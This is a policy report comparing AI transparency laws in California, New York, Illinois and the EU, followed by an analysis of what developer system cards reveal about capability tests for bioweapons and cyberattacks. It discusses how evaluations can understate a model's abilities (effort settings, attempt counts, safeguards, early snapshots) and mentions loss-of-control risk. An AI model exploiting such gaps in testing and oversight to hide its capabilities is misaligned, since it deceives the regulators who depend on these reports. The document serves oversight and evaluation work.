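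The clause on sharing doesn't list internal-use summaries. If a summary described an unreleased model that could find serious flaws in power station software, Cal OES would have to limit access to people with a specific need to know, and nothing in SB 53 expressly authorises it to send the document to the Governor or to federal cybersecurity officials. Nothing expressly forbids it either, so a bold official might decide that those people need to know. The annual reports also leave the summaries out. The summaries are the documents most likely to contain an early warning, but SB 53 gives them a less clear route to other officials than it gives documents about harm that has already happened.

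Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, by suing a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company liable to pay it. A developer can be sued for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework.

### How New York and Illinois differ

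New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The RAISE Act originally required third-party evaluation, but that provision was dropped after fierce opposition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with text close to that of SB 53.

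In May 2026, the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law goes significantly further than California's and New York's by requiring an annual audit.

The table below draws on California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same four kinds of incident, and the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

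| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
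| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
| May officials pass those summaries on? | Not listed in the sharing clause | Yes, to other government bodies | Not listed in the sharing clause |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
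| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

Some published comparisons differ from these texts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, incorrectly gives January 2027 as the start date for SB 53 and 15 days as the deadline in Illinois.

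New York's shorter deadline matters partly because the clock starts once a company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so the company cannot spend two weeks confirming it first. New York also fills the gap in California's sharing clause, since its office may send internal-use summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten framework topics. However, the RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, though CSIS notes that an earlier version had them.

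The most important difference may be that New York's office can write regulations, though it has not yet used this power. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. For example, it could try to require more information after an incident, or have companies send it their frameworks directly. California's agencies have no comparable power to add to what a report must contain. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change which developers the law covered, but the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend new definitions to the Legislature each year.

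Illinois comes closest to independent verification. Each year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company and provide unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor examines whether the company has complied with its reporting duties and how good its internal controls are. These checks don't measure what the model can do, so an auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests its framework promised even if those tests were poor. The state receives a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

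Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which should make it easier to compare companies. Whistleblower protections and a registration duty begin in 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The statute sets no later date for transparency reports or incident reports, so they appear to start in 2027 too.

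None of the three laws fines a frontier developer below the revenue line for publishing an empty report, or no report.

### Which models and companies do the laws cover?

All of this depends on how many models pass 10^26 operations, and published estimates vary. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to follow soon. Brookings wrote that no current model met it. Brookings also placed the threshold several orders of magnitude above existing training runs, which cannot be right, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had already used more than a third of that amount in 2024.

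CSIS used figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing goes into notable models. As of May 2026, Epoch tracked three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that in practice SB 53 would cover only those three models and their two developers.

The conclusion relies too heavily on the estimates. The three models all date from 2025, and at least one flagship model released since then has very likely used as much computing. The statutory count also includes computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on top of an earlier model, which outsiders find hard to estimate. None of the three laws requires a company to publish its computing figure, even in the transparency report, so an official who suspects that a company is just over the threshold has no public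 number to check. A model's absence from Epoch's list is weak evidence that it falls below the threshold.

Companies' own behaviour suggests wider coverage. Anthropic, which has no model among Epoch's three, published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and called it its compliance framework for the law. The website TensorFeed reports that OpenAI published a similar document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Those five fit Brookings' estimate that five to eight companies fall under SB 53, though that estimate is hard to reconcile with Brookings' claim that no model qualifies. But publishing a framework doesn't prove that a company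 considers itself legally bound. Several of METR's twelve companies with published safety policies may have written theirs only because of the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, separate from its frontier AI framework. The policy may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its framework, so a company with two documents can keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, which carries no such penalty. The company still cannot legally make misleading statements in either document about how it manages catastrophic risk. Officials need to check which document contains a promise to know whether they can enforce it.

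It should become clearer in 2027 which companies are covered. New York and Illinois will then require every large frontier developer operating a frontier model in the state to file a disclosure statement, and both states must publish a list of the companies that have filed. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. California has no such list, but its Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and in doing so must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies meet the definitions.

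### The federal attempt to override the states

Most large developers operate across the country, so three similar state laws can work almost like a national one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national compliance standard. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from setting that standard, and it wants federal law to pre-empt, or displace, theirs.

In 2025 Congress considered including a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in a large budget bill, then dropped it. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended that agencies limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further restrictions on funding, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. In March 2026 the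 White House asked Congress for a light-touch national framework that would pre-empt existing and future state laws. According to CSIS, no such framework was in place by June 2026.

After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, the White House briefly explored a mandatory government review of the most capable models before release, but the executive order it issued in June made participation voluntary. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. These agreements give federal officials direct access to models, which none of the three state laws gives state officials, but they depend on the companies' consent.

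California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Cal OES may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, even if the federal rule does not require a report to California. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. Illinois would accept a federal rule as a substitute only if that rule required comparable independent audits.

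Supporters of a national law disagree about what it should contain. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but has long preferred a federal standard. Anthropic's proposal for one would keep public safety frameworks, system cards and whistleblower protections. CSIS argues that Congress should learn from the state laws instead of treating them as an obstacle. If Congress followed either suggestion, officials would still receive reports, and perhaps more consistent ones. If it pre-empted the state laws without creating reporting duties, American officials would again depend on voluntary disclosures.

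## What must developers tell the European Union's AI Office?

The EU's AI Act applies to the large American developers whatever Congress decides, because they also sell their models in Europe. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, is entitled to much more detail than Californian officials are, but developers provide most of it in confidence. The Act sets out their duties in fairly general terms, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet them.

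### Duties under the AI Act

The Act covers far more models than the American laws. According to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. California's threshold is a thousand times as high.

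The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official online copy of the provision, gives the provider of any such model (usually its developer) four main tasks:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
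- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Only the last of these has to be public. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two unless their models pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (*Article 55*, RGPD's copy of the text). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

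The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The lower threshold covers about fifteen more models, by Epoch AI's count. The Commission can also designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission could therefore include a model that used little computing in training but became dangerous in some other way, for instance by computing for longer when it answers.

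These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models that were already on the market, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to official answers from the European Commission (2025). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is well above the European threshold, but Meta released it in 2024, so the later deadline applies.

### Who signed the code of practice

Independent experts prepared the code, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

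In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Google and xAI have therefore promised European officials a detailed report on each of their most capable models, although neither joined the Paris Call. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

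Companies have practical reasons to sign the code. The European Commission (2025) promised that for signatories it would focus on checking whether they follow the code, and Bertuzzi wrote that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. But the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

A company that doesn't sign the code must still meet every duty in the Act. It has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The phrase appears in both Article 53 and the rules for systemic risk (Eduverse, *General-purpose AI models*). Meta could send the AI Office its own safety documents and argue that they serve the same purpose as the code's reports. xAI has to make a similar argument about transparency and copyright. "Adequate" isn't defined in either provision, so a non-signatory has more freedom over what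 it writes but can be less sure that the Commission will accept it. Officials can't compare companies as easily, though they can still demand the missing facts from Meta.

### The Model Documentation Form

The transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which a signatory fills in for each general-purpose model. The form shows who may see each item.

Some of the information is for both regulators and downstream companies, which build products on the model. It includes the provider's name, the release date, the model's general architecture, its input and output types, its intended uses, and the type and origin of its training data. Downstream companies also need technical instructions for integrating the model. The provider gives them this material so that they can meet their own obligations under the Act.

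The AI Office and national authorities can ask for more information, including how the provider designed the training process, how much computing it used and how much energy that took. The provider keeps this information ready but sends it only if they ask.

The computing figure is useful because it shows which models are over the threshold. Californian officials must rely on outside estimates, whereas the AI Office can request the number and the method behind it. The rest of the form mainly records how a company built a model and how others may use it. Officials worried about hacking or biological weapons need the Model Report.

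### Inside the Model Report

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the contents of the Model Report.

Before the first report, the company has to write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. As in California, each company sets its own capability thresholds, which the code calls "systemic risk tiers". But the European tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can already do. Unlike California's law, the code also requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. An official might learn that a developer expects to reach its next hacking tier within nine months.

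**Model description.** The report starts with the model's architecture, capabilities and training. It also describes the versions in use and how their safeguards differ, which matters when a company offers selected customers a less restricted version than the public gets. The company must state whether it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also explain how it intends the model to behave, including the topics on which the model should refuse instructions and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins.

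**Reasons for release.** The company must also explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the safety margin it has allowed for errors in its tests. It has to name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. For example, a company might argue that the risks are acceptable because its model can explain virology but can't help a beginner whose experiment has gone wrong. If a later version can diagnose failed experiments from photographs, that argument no longer holds, and the AI Office can hold the company to its written statement.

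**Risk analysis and test results.** This part most directly concerns what a model can do. The company must provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", along with the tasks, the scoring method, how testers drew out the model's abilities, and any comparison with human performance. It must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place to the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

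For each relevant evaluation, the report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These let an official see whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because it refused to try. But if a model does something alarming in one run out of a hundred, five random samples will miss it about 95% of the time. To partly make up for this, the code requires the company to add any run that materially changes the understanding of a risk, though this works only if the company noticed the run and recognised its importance. The AI Office can also ask for a larger random sample.

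Unlike SB 53, the code also sets standards for the tests themselves. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the relevant criminals or hostile states could, and they need access to versions with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most evaluations. A company that tested a model for an afternoon with simple prompts could not honestly report that it had met these standards.

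There is still no fixed list of tests, so each company chooses the tasks and decides which results are relevant. Two signatories could therefore report on biological weapons using evaluations that officials cannot easily compare.

A signatory must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the process, or the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The report must include or link to any available reports by these evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. It must also describe the access and resources the evaluators had, which California's law lets a company leave out.

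The company has to outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ. It also has to report developments that could change risks more broadly, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

A company must revise the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for release no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident, a near miss or the addition of powerful new tools. If the reason is a change the company made deliberately, it must finish the revision before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the company can show that the model is similarly safe or safer on every risk. Each update must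 include a log of what changed and why. These rules are stricter than California's, which leave the timing largely to each company.

### When the report is due

The company must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may not redact the report unless national security law requires it to. It may send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay.

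The developer needs to include only the reasons for release and any material changes to the wider risks in the interim report, and can submit the test results later. An official could therefore read why a company considers its model safe while the public is already using it, but receive the evidence three weeks later.

A provider can submit its report on launch day and still be on time, and the code gives the AI Office no period to approve or reject it. Officials do learn about a model earlier, because the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission when it knows it is developing a model with systemic risk. Under the code, the provider must then complete its framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. The notice is similar to the reporting of training runs under President Biden's executive order, but it does not include test results.

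The timing also depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of official answers, treats a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. A developer may therefore have to submit a Model Report for a system that only its own staff use. It is much less clear whether this applies when all those staff are outside the EU, for example in California.

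### How the European rules differ from California's

The code and California's SB 53 differ most in who reads the report. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary, while a signatory to the code must show the AI Office the results, the methods and samples of the model's answers. The public may get less under the code than under SB 53. Signatories publish a summarised version of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they need only describe the results at a high level. They need not publish even that if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. A company could therefore comply with the code by giving the AI Office a full report and publishing nothing, although one also subject to SB 53 would still have to publish the summary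 that law requires.

The European duties also have no revenue threshold. The hypothetical start-up that could meet California's requirements with half a page would have to submit a Model Report if it had signed the code. The code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports, but only as far as their limited capacity makes that necessary.

The European rules cover a wider range of harm than SB 53, which is limited to catastrophic risk. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and California's list has no equivalent. In Europe, a developer would have to assess whether its model could run a persuasive deception campaign before an election,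 even if such a campaign would cause no deaths or property damage.

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This wider scope gives officials more information about models, but some of it may be less precise. Testers can much more easily measure whether a model finds flaws in software than whether it would weaken democracy.

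Incident reporting differs most in its deadlines. Instead of California's usual 15 days, the European code has four deadlines for an initial report, depending on what the model's involvement led to:

| Outcome | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
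| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the harm, or reasonably suspects that the model caused it. They can be longer in exceptional circumstances.

A signatory has five days to report the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. California's definitions mostly leave out such thefts. The same five-day deadline would cover an AI-driven break-in without casualties, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. California sets a shorter deadline only for imminent danger, which must be reported within 24 hours.

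The European reports also contain more than the short, plain statement that Cal OES asks for. The first report to the AI Office covers the chain of events, the model's role, the harm and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it has to send a final report that analyses the root cause.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

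For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can now:

- request documents and information;
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it;
- require a company to reduce a risk;
- restrict a model's availability, or have the company withdraw or recall it;
- impose a fine.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

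The power to evaluate a model may be more useful to officials than the fine. American state officials have no such power and must judge a company's report from other documents. The AI Office could rerun a hacking test and compare the score with the one in the Model Report. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it might even do so before the model's public release.

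So far the European Commission seems to prefer talking with providers to using its formal powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

The AI Office needed its formal powers within weeks, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators,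 and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

A complete Model Report should already contain much of this, including the evaluators' access. Some recipients may not have signed the code, or may have sent thin reports. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the request to every provider because it had been in close contact with some for months, which suggests that it knew less about the recipients. A formal request also puts more pressure on a company to answer accurately. If the company ignores it, the Commission can send a second, stronger demand and then fine the company for not replying. Article 101 of the Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to such requests.

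In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents.

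The Commission is still settling its procedures, and *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give it five years to fine a company. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A developer could therefore be fined long after its model had become obsolete. That possibility might make a company more careful about what it writes, but it would not help an official who needs correct information right away.

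The duties of model developers kept their original dates when a 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, delayed other parts of the law. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). During the negotiations, Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had pointed out that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over model developers.

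### What is known about the reports filed so far

The Commission has disclosed very little about the Model Reports it holds. In its account of the first year, it confirms that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it, and that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025. The account omits the number of Model Reports, the models they cover and any assessment of their quality. Some companies have described their own compliance, but these descriptions don't replace the Model Reports. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), for instance, reports that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety work fits the code.

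The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover the information that signatories send to the AI Office under the safety and security chapter. This is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model failed to help make a nerve agent could show someone how to make it succeed. But it also means that outsiders cannot judge whether the Model Reports are any good. A researcher who reads a vague system card cannot tell whether the AI Office received hundreds of pages of test results or the same vague text. The code also gives Californian officials no right to see the European report on a model that they too have to worry about.

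Outsiders can find out some things independently. The code obliges signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. A company normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Officials and journalists would notice if those findings contradicted the company's public claims, but they still could not tell whether the company had told the AI Office the truth all along.

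The AI Office may also get information from people who work with AI providers, who can report suspected violations through a confidential channel it has opened. An employee who ran the tests would know whether a Model Report had left out the worst result.

In November 2026 three campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, objected in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the computing figures and evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

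## How much does a report reveal about what a model can do?

Few officials outside the AI Office will ever see a Model Report. For everyone else, the fullest account of a new model's abilities is usually its system card. Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Tracing one of its claims from the feared harm to the company's conclusion shows roughly how much a reader can learn.

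### A claim about biological weapons

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. Anthropic already treated the previous model, Mythos 5.1, as having that ability. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, it depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the extremely specialised experts it would need to design and deploy such a weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not meet CB-2.

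A complete test would mean designing a new weapon, so Anthropic had teams work with the model on two other problems, apparently chosen as safer substitutes. One involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare-earth elements. The teams submitted reports, and graders scored them. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the card:

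- No report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, was 8.4 days.
- 13 of the 16 bacteriophage participants, and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

Anthropic adds that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but that it cited papers of only superficial relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were. An official therefore learns what kind of work the teams did, how the model compares with another one, and why the company considers it safe enough, which is much more than California's law would have required Anthropic to disclose. The company's reasoning is that the model saves experts a lot of time, but the plans they produce with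 it would probably not work.

The decision seems to depend mostly on the feasibility score. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but asks what higher score would have triggered the threshold, which is unclear. Without a figure fixed in advance, an official can't tell whether 3 out of 10 is well below the threshold or close enough that the next model could cross it, and a company can choose the cutoff after it has seen the results.

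The comparison with working unaided is also weaker than it looks, because the 15 days are the graders' estimate and the participants were guessing about something they hadn't tried. The difference could be measured instead. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to speed up the same software. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up, and METR published a confidence interval to show how uncertain that figure was. Anthropic could run the bacteriophage scenario in the same way, with one group working without any model, although it would need to find more experts.

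The test conditions also limit how much the results reveal. CB-2 is about a well-resourced team, which could spend months on a weapon, but the participants' task was built around 16 hours. The teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic said had to do with particular products and tools and were not necessarily the model's fault. That explanation is a warning, because a determined group could fix its tools and get further.

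The LessWrong review found similar weaknesses in the card for Mythos 5.1. The decision depended on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no third-party check of this part of the assessment. The review still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz and the review both accept Anthropic's conclusions about successive models but doubt that its method will work for much longer. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the method would give advance warning of a model that does reach the threshold.

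Anthropic has become less sure of its judgement on CB-2. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, it called that judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and in September it stated its conclusion on Mythos 5.1 with some uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous risk report, so officials comparing the cards may find that "below CB-2" does not mean the same thing throughout the year.

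A company may also take protective measures when it rates a model "below CB-2". *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic introduced such measures for both kinds of weapon in June, although it had concluded that the model met only CB-1. The post proposes intermediate warning levels, tied to the particular obstacles a model helps people overcome, which would give an official more information than a yes or no.

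### The same step in an OpenAI report

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets without human direction. An official could use that description to decide whether to warn power companies.

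noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the release, collects the scores behind the claim. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on its first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol managed 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI also discloses that it measured the highest cybersecurity scores without the safeguards in its public product, on a version that customers can't use.

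These results are easier to interpret than Anthropic's feasibility scores. A computer can mark most hacking tasks, so the outcome depends less on a few experts' opinions, and readers can see how many attempts the model had. Deciding whether the scores reach a threshold still requires judgement. OpenAI's explanation of "Critical" contains no number, so nobody could calculate from it whether 88% on SRE-Bench is enough.

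More importantly, OpenAI was reporting that a model had crossed a threshold, while Anthropic was reporting that one had not. A developer can show that a model can break into a well-protected system by documenting a single success. To show that it can't, the developer has to persuade readers that it tried hard enough to make the model succeed. Officials can therefore accept a report that a model has crossed a threshold on fairly little evidence, but they need to know much more about the testing before they rely on a report that it hasn't.

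Before the release, OpenAI also published *Path to Astra*, which described the company's preparations for a model with such abilities and said that only a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions at first. OpenAI kept revising the card after the release. On 22 September it added a note that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, with new results in an appendix, so an official who quotes the card should record the version's date.

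### Why elicitation decides what a score means

A test score describes a model working under particular conditions. If testers change the conditions, the same model can look weak or dangerous.

Developers let users choose how much computing a model uses on a problem. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an engineering guide to Anthropic's June card, reports that one model scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort. But two days after publishing that card, Anthropic corrected it to say that Fable 5 had performed best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high rather than maximum effort. Because the best setting varies, testers have to try several to find a model's limit.

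The RNA design task in the Mythos 5.1 card shows how a model's budget can affect a conclusion about weapons. Human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. Mythos 5.1 got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write). The LessWrong review estimates that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources, and recommends that Anthropic either raise the budget or show how the score changes as the budget grows. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, so even twenty million would cost $800, a small sum for a well-resourced weapons programme.

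**Attempts.** A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to complete a long series of steps to carry out an attack. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published on Substack, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 of the 32 steps in the best of its ten attempts. The analysis could not estimate a trend in best attempts across models, because testers had given most of the older models fewer attempts or fewer tokens. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) plots progress through the range against the number of tokens used, so a reader can see whether the model was still improving when it reached its token limit.

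**Safeguards.** Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) found that their scores differed by 5.1 percentage points in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. The gap is presumably much wider on real hacking tasks. Officials need scores with safeguards on, which indicate what an ordinary customer can do today, and scores with safeguards off, which indicate what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the safeguards.

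Outsiders may not know which safeguards are on. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, found that Anthropic had added a background measure to its June models without explicitly telling users, and that the measure reduced performance on some advanced tasks. A government tester using the ordinary product could have recorded a low score and underestimated the underlying model's abilities.

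Developers often have a model tested before they finish training it, and an early version's abilities can differ considerably from the final model's. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that UK AISI found a substantial gap in ability between the early version of Mythos Preview that it first examined and the final one. METR (2026) also worked with an early snapshot, of Mythos 5.2, and dates its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release.

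Third-party evaluators work only under the conditions that the developer allows. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic employee. It could also test the model for 10 business days, half the period that the EU code treats as suitable for most evaluations. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR discloses all this, which helps readers decide how far to trust its findings. The findings concern the model's ability to do AI research, so they cannot be used to check the claim about biological weapons.

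### What twenty failures can prove

Even when testers choose good conditions, they may not run a test often enough. If a developer reports that its model tried 20 times to break into a test network and failed every time, the model might still succeed with more attempts.

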